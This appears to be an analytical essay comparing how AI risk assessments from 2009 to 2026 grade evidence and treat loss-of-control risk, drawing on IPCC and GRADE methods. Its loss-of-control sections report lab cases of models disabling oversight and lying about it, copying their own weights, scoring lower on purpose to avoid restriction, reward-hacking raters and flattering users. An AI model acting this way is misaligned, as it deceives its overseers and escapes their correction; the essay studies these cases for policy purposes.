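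Any reviewer of the drafts could point out a missing study, which gave the writers an informal substitute for a search. Specialists may well find important work that a keyword search would miss, but they are also likely to think first of work by people they know.

These arguments justify admitting preprints and company documents, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping no record of the search. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of documents about how to report AI evaluations, most of them frameworks, guidance, position papers and regulatory texts. It found that the standard tools for judging bias in empirical studies did not apply to such material, but it still recorded its screening, removed three duplicates and arrived at 52 documents, including publications by governments and industry bodies. This shows that a review can use unreviewed sources and still document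 its search, though the job was far smaller than a report with 1,366 references and does not prove that Bengio's writers could have documented everything.

A reasonable compromise would have been to document the literature search for a few questions that policy is most likely to depend on, such as whether AI helps novices make weapons. For other questions, each section could have briefly noted where its writers had looked. This would have added little to the report's length and given critics who suspected selective citation a way to check for it.

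### Sources in the 2026 reports

In the sections on the 2026 edition's purpose and process, Bengio and colleagues give a cutoff date for evidence and describe how drafts were reviewed, but they do not describe a search method or repeat the six indicators. The indicators were of little use as a test of quality, but they did tell readers what the writers were looking for.

The new edition is more explicit about how the kind of evidence varies by topic. Its introduction says that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical support, while its assessment of risks that may come from future capabilities had to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A long list of citations on a future risk may therefore include no observation of the harm itself.

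The asterisk is still used, with a better definition. It now marks any paper published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half of its authors affiliated with one. Under this wording, journal and conference papers are no longer exempt. A preprint with exactly half its authors in industry would have received an asterisk in 2025 but no longer qualifies.

The labels do not yet fully match the updated definition and still seem to depend partly on where a paper appeared. Of the first 50 references in the 2026 Report, 33 have an asterisk, but the AlphaFold 3 article still has none. Neither does the conference paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A paper that applied the transformer to images had no asterisk in 2025, when the writers cited the conference version, but had one in 2026, when they cited the preprint.

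The opening chapter of the UN Panel's first report numbers its citations but does not mark which sources come from companies. Such a mark would be useful, given the dispute over members' ties to the industry. The panel promises a balanced evaluation of the data and says its report reflects the "best available evidence" in a field where any snapshot will need revision. The British representative had asked the panel to publish its procedures. Readers would need them to know what "best" meant when two studies disagreed, or when the only study came from the company that made the product.

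## How the strength of evidence is stated

Climate scientists and medical researchers have formal systems for grading how strongly evidence supports a claim. The scientists who assessed AI have mostly used ordinary words such as "skeptical", "likely" and "well established".

### The climate panel's system

Authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) follow the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). They first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the degree of agreement on the finding as low, medium or high.

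These two judgements form a grid of nine cells, which the authors use to rate their confidence in the finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Better evidence and wider agreement both raise confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could reach different levels from the same cell. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors write "limited evidence, low agreement" instead of assigning a confidence level, and explain the judgement in the text.

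A second scale ties words to the probability of an outcome.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Confidence is separate from likelihood. For example, a person can have very high confidence that a fair coin is about as likely as not to land heads.

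IPCC authors used to attach numbers to confidence as well. They stopped in 2010, the year the InterAcademy Council reviewed the panel's methods. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the council advised authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and not to use the confidence scale to put subjective probabilities on ill-defined outcomes. Under the revised rules, authors should normally state the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high.

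Authors must also write a "traceable account" of how they judged the evidence and agreement, which critics can then dispute. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest each author write down a personal assessment before discussion starts.

The panel still uses this system, but there is now more literature than its authors can cover. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the share of indexed climate literature the IPCC cited fell from 60 per cent in its first assessment to around 15 per cent in its sixth. A rating of "robust evidence" can only reflect the studies that the panel's authors have read.

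### Medicine's system

Medical reviewers commonly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence on an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low.

Reviewers then move the rating up or down. *Acute and chronic effects of stretching on balance*, a review that used the system, lists five reasons for moving it down:

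- The studies have flaws in design or execution that could bias the results.
- Their results differ for reasons nobody can explain.
- They are indirect, meaning that they examined different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- They are imprecise, often because they had few participants.
- Researchers or sponsors may have published only the favourable results.

Reviewers can raise a rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

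The rating also determines the wording. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. At the lowest level, they write that the effects are "very uncertain".

Some of these tests would be useful for AI. GRADE users would have to explain the widely differing results for GitHub Copilot or mark the evidence down for inconsistency. They also learn to suspect publication bias when the evidence comes from small, industry-funded studies. Indirectness is an even more common problem. For example, Bengio describes experiments in which an AI system sometimes beat experts with internet access at planning the production of biological weapons. A plan is only indirect evidence about whether someone could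 make the weapon, because making it also takes materials and laboratory skill.

But people mostly use GRADE to judge whether a treatment works, which researchers can often test in a trial. Nobody can run a randomised trial of society losing control of AI, so most findings about future risks would get GRADE's lowest rating. That would be fair, but it would not help a minister tell the findings apart. The IPCC's system is a better model for AI because it includes theory, models and expert judgement as kinds of evidence.

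### What the words meant in 2009 and 2025

Horvitz and Selman gave no scale or time period for the panel's "overall skepticism", or for the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes that one subgroup wanted to tell the public about, so "low" could mean a one-in-ten chance this century or a one-in-a-million chance of it ever happening.

The chairs did not state their grounds either, and they left out the rationale that the subgroup wanted to share. They come closest to an explanation in a later passage about the Asilomar meeting, where they mention that AI scientists openly found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

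Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely it was. Both fit poorly with a verdict that it was unlikely. The IPCC's later rules would not have allowed a likelihood to be assigned to an outcome that still needed a definition.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report states the strength of its evidence more carefully. It separates well-established harms, such as scams and biased outputs, from risks for which evidence is still emerging, such as AI-enabled hacking and large-scale effects on jobs. It also identifies gaps in the evidence and says in its introduction that in many cases it "does not put forward confident views".

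Neither the introduction nor the executive summary defines a scale of confidence or likelihood, and the table of contents lists no section on one. Readers have to work out how "broad consensus" compares with "high-level consensus", or how probable a "modest-likelihood" risk is. One of the few graded ratings in the summary comes from an AI developer, which had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". The summary does not explain what the company meant by either word.

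The division into established and emerging risks can also mislead. The summary lists privacy violations among the well-established harms, but later says that researchers have found no evidence that they are widespread. Both statements can be true, because the first is about whether the harm occurs and the second is about how often. A formal rating would have required the writers to choose which they were rating.

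### Three findings on the climate panel's grid

The table below applies the IPCC grid to three findings from the 2025 Report. The ratings are only illustrative. They do not come from Bengio or his colleagues, and other readers could reasonably choose different ones.

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to make fake intimate images of others without consent, and this causes harm | Robust | High | Very high confidence, or a plain statement of fact |
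| The AI of late 2024 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control | Medium | High | High confidence |
| Loss of control will occur within several years | Limited | Low | No confidence level and no likelihood |

For fake intimate images, the rating adds little, since Bengio already calls the harm well established. It could even obscure the lack of reliable statistics, which he also notes, on how often fake content causes harm. A claim about frequency would need its own, much lower rating. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite somewhat better data from a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated such images of them. However, people may not know that an image of them exists.

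Unlike the phrase "broad consensus", the second rating separates expert agreement from the strength of the evidence. Experts largely agreed that AI did not yet have the necessary capabilities, but the evidence is rated "medium" because it came partly from tests that Bengio describes as "spot checks", which often miss hazards. Someone who trusted the tests more could rate the evidence "robust" and arrive at very high confidence.

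The rating also doesn't show how soon it might become outdated. A rating from January 2025 would have needed review by September 2026, when the UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident.

The third rating, "limited evidence, low agreement", is the most informative, even though it contains no confidence level. Readers who see it are less likely to mistake a lack of proof for a low probability. It also rules out summarizing expert disagreement as "about as likely as not", a phrase that Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using to express a lack of knowledge.

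Still, "low agreement" is less informative than what Bengio writes, which is that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the outcome would be severe. The grid doesn't record severity, and "low agreement" could equally describe a much milder dispute. A rating would therefore work best alongside a sentence like Bengio's.

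### Scenarios and forecasts in the 2026 Report

Bengio and colleagues did not define "likely" or "plausible" in the introduction to the 2026 edition either. They tried to make the uncertainty about future capabilities more concrete by adding a few numerical forecasts and four scenarios without probabilities.

The scenarios come from the OECD.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
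|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of help | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on well-defined computer tasks | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many digital tasks that might take a professional a month, under broad direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
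| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, but still mostly lag at physical ones | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four OECD scenarios. It concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of them, and deliberately assigns no probabilities because the future of AI is too uncertain. The scenarios do not cover every possibility, such as rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. The OECD developed them by reviewing the literature, extrapolating existing trends, using foresight methods such as horizon scanning and interviewing nine experts. An OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts.

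This restraint is sensible, but Bengio and colleagues present all four scenarios as plausible without mentioning what the experts interviewed by the OECD expected by 2030. Those experts described levels of performance that matched the two middle scenarios, though they considered a wide range plausible. Without this information, a policymaker could easily conclude that the experts had no view about which outcomes were more probable.

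The scenarios are also less independent of the 2026 Report than their OECD label suggests. One of the nine experts was Bengio. Six others, including Stuart Russell, were senior advisers to the Report, and another worked at the AI Security Institute, which supplied much of its secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, had no role in the Report or post at the institute. Hobbs and colleagues also thank members of the Report's writing team for their input. It was reasonable to consult these people, who know the subject well, but their agreement with the Report adds little outside confirmation.

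The numerical forecasts draw on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions. In one of its studies, experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI models would correctly answer 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027, and 75 per cent by 2030. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems designed to challenge AI. The median forecast for electricity was that AI would account for 7.4 per cent of American use by the end of 2030. These forecasts date from 2025 and can be checked when their target dates arrive.

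Another forecast in this pilot survey, which METR (2025) ran with the institute, concerns whether AI will speed up its own development. Respondents estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

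The median answer was 20 per cent among the survey's eight experts, who had technical experience in AI or experience of forecasting its progress, and 8 per cent among its ten "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records at prediction. Both groups then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 per cent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether AI would reach that level, rather than what would follow.

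Bengio and colleagues report the 20 per cent, the 8 per cent and the rise to 18 per cent, and call the study a pilot, but they do not mention how few people took part. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth- and fifth-highest answers, so replacing one or two people could have changed it noticeably. METR itself warned that its experts were not representative of the field, and that some of the combined figures were fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. Policymakers should treat the 20 per cent as the view of a small group, not as an estimate from the AI research community.

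Putting these numbers into the IPCC's terms would hide the difference between the groups. Both 20 and 8 per cent count as "unlikely", though 8 per cent is also "very unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer exact probabilities or ranges to words when there is enough information to support them. There was not enough here, and giving both medians and both sample sizes would have helped readers more than a word or a percentage alone.

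### The case for calibrated language

If each edition rated its confidence in words with fixed meanings, readers could see whether the writers' confidence had changed from one edition to the next. In January 2025, Bengio wrote of a broad consensus that current AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control. A year later, the executive summary of the new edition said that current systems lacked them but were improving in relevant areas, and it didn't mention a consensus. Some experts may have changed their minds, or an editor may have shortened the sentence.

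Calibration also makes forecasters accountable. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains that its organisers prefer specific, testable questions to vague claims about artificial general intelligence. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster predicts that self-driving taxis will have a 2.2 per cent share of ride-hailing in 2027, based on a trend of yearly doubling. The experts' median forecast was 7.3 per cent. It should be clear by 2028 who was closer, a check that was never possible for the 2009 panel's "low likelihood".

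Bommasani (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. NeurIPS is a leading annual AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He was in the writing group for both editions of the International AI Safety Report, which he considers the best available synthesis. But he argues that there is no established process for forming a consensus, and that the Report's writers already have enough to do.

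Bommasani wants NeurIPS to begin with pilots that borrow from the IPCC. The IPCC recruits experts through a broad call for nominations, and they meet repeatedly to try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Where they fail, they use calibrated terms and record dissent instead of forcing a consensus. NeurIPS has the advantage that many researchers already attend and trust it, but it depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which has an obvious interest in policy. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this conflict of interest as it does those in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference cannot step aside from its sponsors as easily as a reviewer can from one paper.

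Calibrated terms are also difficult to use as a fallback because the IPCC's rules let authors assign a likelihood to an event only when evidence and agreement are good enough to support high confidence. The likelihood scale therefore works best where experts already agree about the evidence. Where they disagree, they can use the grid to report the disagreement, but it does not give them a probability.

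### The danger of false precision

The main objection to calibrated language is that it could make guesses look like measurements. In METR's pilot, participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. An average of the two groups' estimates would match almost nobody's opinion. The gap remained even when participants assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold.

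People can also misstate what a number means when they report it. LEAP asked its panelists about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, pointed out that it had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, rather than the probability that each scenario would match reality best out of the three. The institute agreed to correct this. The commenter also suspected that the answers were not probabilities at all, since the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Ministers' offices will probably make similar mistakes, since even forecasting specialists do.

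Readers can misread even well-labelled words. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret terms such as "unlikely" differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. This matters for AI, where the outcomes range from a bad search result to human extinction. The IPCC also applied its own system inconsistently. Before the 2010 reform, one of its three working groups relied mainly on likelihood, another combined likelihood with confidence, and the third used only descriptions of evidence and agreement. Consistency may be harder for AI assessments, which have to cover equally varied subjects with far less time to train their writers.

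These are good reasons to be sparing with probabilities, but much weaker reasons for refusing to rate evidence at all. The 2025 Report could have described the evidence and agreement behind each key finding without giving probabilities. Briefly explaining each rating would have taken some work, but the key findings fill only two pages. The report could then have kept probabilities for questions with an agreed measure and a deadline, such as AI's share of electricity use in 2030. The chance of losing control of AI "within the next several years" has neither, and the report could hardly have rated it more precisely than "limited evidence, low agreement".

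## How the assessments treated catastrophic risk

In 2008 AAAI asked its panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures" and to consider policies that might constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The panel started from public fear and had to decide how much of it was justified. The 2025 International AI Safety Report examined what capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control, and why it might do so.

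### What the 2009 panel concluded

The subgroup on public fears looked at popular expectations of utopia, which Horvitz and Selman associate with Kurzweil's "technological singularity", and of catastrophe, in which people lose control of intelligent machines. The panelists were sceptical of a singularity, an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup thought that the public, futurists and science fiction writers dwelt on these extremes and overlooked the ordinary problems of putting AI to use. It wanted scientists to reassure people and turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

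Panel members still broadly agreed that research into better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, so that fewer outcomes would be unexpected. Some also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish between different kinds of accelerating intelligence, since each might carry different risks.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years later, Selman summed up the panel's mood as "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside the field, and panelists found them too alarmist. The chairs' comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting helps explain this reaction. Molecular biologists had met there during a moratorium on their own research, after a rapid series of discoveries, whereas AI had made what the chairs called "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

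Slow progress was a good reason not to hurry, because it would leave time to study a danger as it emerged, but it was a weaker reason to think the danger would never come. The panel's advice on research allowed for the possibility that it would come. Its advice on public outreach did not, and would have had scientists reassuring the public before anyone had done the research.

### The warning about malware

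The panel took a more precautionary approach to crime. The chairs described malicious software that might learn about particular people and organisations over a long period and through a growing number of channels, then take damaging and perhaps secret action against them. They knew of no such case, but the panelists thought it wise to start work on security, cryptography, intrusion detection and user modelling "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

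The 2009 AAAI panel proposed preparing for AI malware but reassuring people about loss of control, although neither threat had yet appeared. This was probably because predicting AI malware required no new theory of machine behaviour. Criminals already wrote viruses, and better tools would make them more harmful. Loss of control depended on machines acting against people's wishes in ways that nobody had seen.

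The warning about malware has held up well. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Bengio and colleagues also found that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in attacks, though part of their evidence came from AI companies' own security analyses.

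The panel expected viruses and worms with learning built in, while the people Anthropic caught were trying to use a commercial general-purpose model. Research on intrusion detection would have been useful against both, so the panel's advice was good even though it did not predict the exact form of the crime.

### From anxieties to expected impact, 2014 to 2017

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that set out his plan for AI100, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as one of 18 topics for study. He asked whether it was possible, what paths might lead to it, and what research would help people understand and prevent it. He mentioned both a slow, "insidious" path and a fast one. The 2009 panel, which he co-chaired, had offered a verdict on loss of control, but five years later he treated it as an open question.

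He also continued to treat fear as a problem in its own right. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and studies could reduce them by showing either that the feared outcomes were infeasible or how to make those outcomes less likely. He didn't mention that a study might instead find a real danger and no remedy. In another passage he asked whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop valuable research.

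The first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence was more dismissive in 2016. Its members "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They reasoned that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future. They added that AI systems were still specialised, and that each application took years of careful work.

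This was a reasonable judgement about the near future, and the standing committee had asked the panel only about the years to 2030. But the panel's overview also described a race of superhuman robots as not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The claim that such robots are probably impossible covers all future technology, and the overview contains no argument for it.

The similar tone of the 2009 and 2016 assessments is weak evidence that scientists reached the same view independently, because some of the same people worked on both. Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni and Sarit Kraus served on both panels. Three other members of the 2009 panel, Barbara Grosz, Alan Mackworth and Eric Horvitz, sat on the committee that framed the 2016 study.

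One of the 2017 Asilomar Principles calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones. Expected impact is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of its effects. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill a billion people has an expected toll of a million deaths. Someone could therefore agree with the 2009 panel that catastrophe was unlikely and still endorse a great deal of preparation.

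But the principle gives little guidance without a probability. If the chance in this example were one in a billion, the expected toll would be one death. The signatories did not have to agree on which figure was more accurate, which probably made the principle easier to sign.

### How the 2025 Report reasons about loss of control

The 2025 International AI Safety Report has a ten-page section on loss of control, which it defines as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In "passive" versions, people hand over important decisions to AI systems and stop checking them, because the systems are too fast or opaque or because people trust them too much. In "active" versions, AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, for example by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. Most of the section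 concerns the active versions.

The central step in assessing the risk is to ask separately whether AI systems will develop capabilities that would allow them to undermine human control, and whether some of them would use those capabilities to do so. Bengio points out that predicting the capabilities is not enough, because there must also be a reason to expect harmful use.

Bengio gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the effect. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance that the capabilities will arrive within some period, and a 10 per cent chance that a system would then use them against its overseers, puts the overall risk at 5 per cent. Someone who reverses the two figures gets the same result. The first person should want research on how AI systems behave, and the second should watch how fast the systems improve.

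The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists ten capabilities that researchers have proposed as relevant to catastrophic risk. They include acting autonomously over many steps, deceiving people, evading oversight, making copies of itself, carrying out cyberattacks and recognising the situation it is running in. Nobody knows which combination would be enough to cause a catastrophe. That also depends on what a system has access to and how well people supervise it, so with better safeguards a system would need greater capabilities to cause one.

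Bengio found that existing systems could not undermine human control, but that some had rudimentary versions of the capabilities needed to do so. An outside organisation that tested OpenAI's o1 model for the company concluded that the model had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing goals by evading oversight. Bengio forecast that sufficient capabilities were unlikely to arrive within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule them out.

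A person could instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or because they believe AI should replace humanity. Bengio quotes a founding figure of modern machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession", but finds little evidence about how many people would act on such a motive.

Most of the discussion is about misalignment, an AI system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. Bengio describes two causes, with an experiment for each.

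- In *goal misspecification*, developers reward the wrong thing. Researchers trained a system to summarise texts, using ratings from people who had little time to check the results. The summaries became more convincing and less accurate, and often contained invented quotations that the raters believed.
- In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system learns the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, where the coin always appeared in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

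Both experiments show that training can produce unintended behaviour, though neither comes close to a catastrophe. Bengio found mixed evidence on whether such behaviour gets worse as systems improve. People will find it harder to judge work on more complex tasks, and more capable systems seem better at exploiting mistakes in feedback. On the other hand, human feedback has made some misbehaviour, such as offensive outputs, much rarer, and AI can help people give better feedback.

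Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere if the system can tell when people are observing it. Bengio compares such a system to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home. In early 2025 this kind of behaviour was mainly a theoretical possibility, and experiments had not shown how likely it was.

Another argument, a mathematical one, is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would usually do better by avoiding oversight, because almost any goal is harder to achieve reliably if an overseer might interfere. Even a machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Some mathematical models formally support this idea, but Bengio identifies two weaknesses. Some of the key results falsely assume that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible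 way. Many of the mathematical models also rely on the concept of an AI system's "goals", which researchers can't directly observe in current AI systems.

Losing control of AI might not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Researchers have described the paths from loss of control to human extinction only "in broad strokes".

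Breaking the argument into steps is clearly better than stating general scepticism, because readers can see which step they doubt. Someone may accept the coin experiment, reject the mathematical argument and change their mind about capabilities after the next round of tests. But it cannot supply missing evidence, and much of the evidence on capabilities came from tests that AI companies ran or paid for. Bengio wanted more evidence from independent evaluators because companies' economic interests may bias the evidence they collect.

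### Misuse of dangerous knowledge

For deliberate misuse, it is easier to say whether anyone would use AI to cause harm, because some people already want to steal money or build weapons. The uncertainty is about how much AI adds to what they could do without it.

For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio found that AI could give instructions and help with troubleshooting, but an attacker would still need considerable resources and expertise. Much of the relevant research is classified, which prevents a full assessment. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to say how much material obstacles hindered attackers. The UN Panel's members wrote in July that AI was lowering the expertise required, though the extent of the risk remained poorly understood.

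Cyberattacks are easier to study, because researchers can test an AI system on real software. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities. The United Nations panel reports that a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test in which agents must reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws first, so these results don't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

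### The evidence dilemma

Bengio justifies covering risks without conclusive data by citing what he calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared or make it too late to reduce the harm. His example of a sudden risk is cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

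A simple inequality, which is not in the report, shows what the dilemma depends on. Suppose that precautions would cost *c* and would fully prevent a disaster if people took them in time. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it strikes, and *w* the chance that a clear warning comes early enough to act on. Leaving aside the cost of precautions taken after a warning, acting now is better than waiting when:

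*c* < *p* × (1 − *w*) × *L*

The 2009 panel thought *p* was low, and its description of steady progress suggests it also expected *w* to be high. Bengio's point is mostly about *w*. If capabilities jump, or if systems behave well only when observed, a clear warning may not come in time. A person can therefore accept the panel's estimate of *p* and still object to waiting.

The inequality also limits the argument, because waiting is still the better choice if *c* is large and *p* is tiny. Research is usually cheap, but delaying a useful technology may be very expensive. Bengio acknowledges this by reminding policymakers to consider the cost of preparation and the possibility that the risk will not materialise. He also describes a partial solution, in which companies and governments agree in advance on measures triggered by particular evidence, or require developers to show that a model is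 safe before releasing it.

The dilemma is too permissive a guide to what a report should cover, because evidence can be weak for both serious and baseless dangers. Bengio and colleagues made the dilemma more central in 2026, when they gave it as the reason for concentrating on emerging risks, which scientists understand least. Before a report covers a topic, there should also be a plausible mechanism and some relevant observations. The section on loss of control meets that standard.

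### The wording of the 2026 Report and the UN Panel

The two reports of 2026 both treat loss of control as a serious subject, in noticeably different language.

| | Bengio, 2025 Report | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 Report | United Nations, UN Panel's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Ten-page section | Eight-page section | An item in a list on AI agents, with shorter mentions elsewhere |
| Regaining control | "No clear path" | "Extremely costly or impossible" | Reliable methods for keeping control "are lacking" |
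| Systems at the time | Not capable of undermining control | "Early signs" of relevant capabilities, at insufficient levels | Evidence "is accumulating" that agents violate instructions |
| What the risk depends on | Capabilities and their use | Capabilities, propensity to use them harmfully, and deployment environment | Growing autonomy and inadequate oversight |
| Evidence dilemma | Acting early and waiting both have costs | The same | Mainly that evidence may arrive too late |

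The most useful addition in the 2026 Report is a third factor, the deployment environment, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what a model can access and what it has permission to do. An AI agent that can rent computing power has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. Including this factor makes the analysis more practical, because governments and companies can change these conditions even if nobody has solved misalignment.

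The new edition also reported more experiments. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. One model in the same study copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights. Some models scored lower on capability tests when given information that high scores would restrict their use. Bengio and colleagues cautioned that the behaviour appeared in specific laboratory settings, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

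The UN Panel was less restrained. Its members wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy. They also wrote that agentic AI "demands action" to keep society from deploying systems that could cause catastrophic harm, which is hard to reconcile with the Panel's promise not to prescribe policy. Their report covers many more subjects than the 2026 Report in far fewer pages, which may explain why it moves so quickly from laboratory experiments to catastrophe. The 2026 Report has more for readers to examine if they doubt that step.

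Mandates also determine which catastrophes the assessments cover. The General Assembly limited the UN Panel to non-military matters, and the panel's members left out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Bengio's 2025 Report leaves lethal autonomous weapons to other forums, and the first AI100 panel excluded military uses. Horvitz had included warfare in his 2014 list and asked how competition might push all sides towards autonomous targeting. The later reports lack findings on such dangers because of their mandates, so the omission is not evidence of how severe the dangers are.

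### The case for concentrating on present harms

Those who see speculation about catastrophic risk as a distraction can point first to people whom existing AI has already harmed. The UN Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It also links chatbots that flatter and agree with vulnerable users to several deaths. Officials can investigate these harms, pass laws against them and check whether the laws work, but they can't do this for a scenario whose mechanism is uncertain and whose timing is unknown.

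The 2026 Report had a narrower scope than the 2025 one. It covered loss of control but had no separate sections on bias and privacy, so a minister who read only that report would have learned less about those harms than one who read the 2025 report.

Exaggerated fear of AI can also lead to deaths. Horvitz argued in 2014 that delays in bringing useful AI into hospitals and onto roads caused unnecessary deaths, and that these delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns raised about AI. The first AI100 panel added that fear and suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

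The objection is strongest against assessments that use expected impact without evidence. If the imagined loss is large enough, any probability above zero can justify any precaution, so whoever invents the worst scenario will always win the argument, regardless of the research.

### The case for assessing unlikely outcomes

The argument from severity starts from the fact that some mistakes cannot be corrected. A government can amend a bad privacy law after seeing its effects, but nobody could learn from human extinction. A government that waits for conclusive evidence of such a harm will act too late to prevent it.

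Assessing a risk also takes far fewer resources than acting on it. The 2009 panel considered large-scale loss of control unlikely but still wanted research on verifying complex systems. Its members did not need to settle the probability first, because the research would be useful either way. Careful study is also the best way to find out whether a danger is real. Horvitz expected that studies might reduce anxiety by showing that an outcome was infeasible.

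The two kinds of harm may also have a common cause. The UN Panel says chatbots flatter users because people prefer answers that agree with them. The misleading summaries Bengio describes arose in a similar way, because the system learned what raters would approve of instead of what was true. Work on this problem could protect vulnerable teenagers now and make more powerful systems easier to control later.

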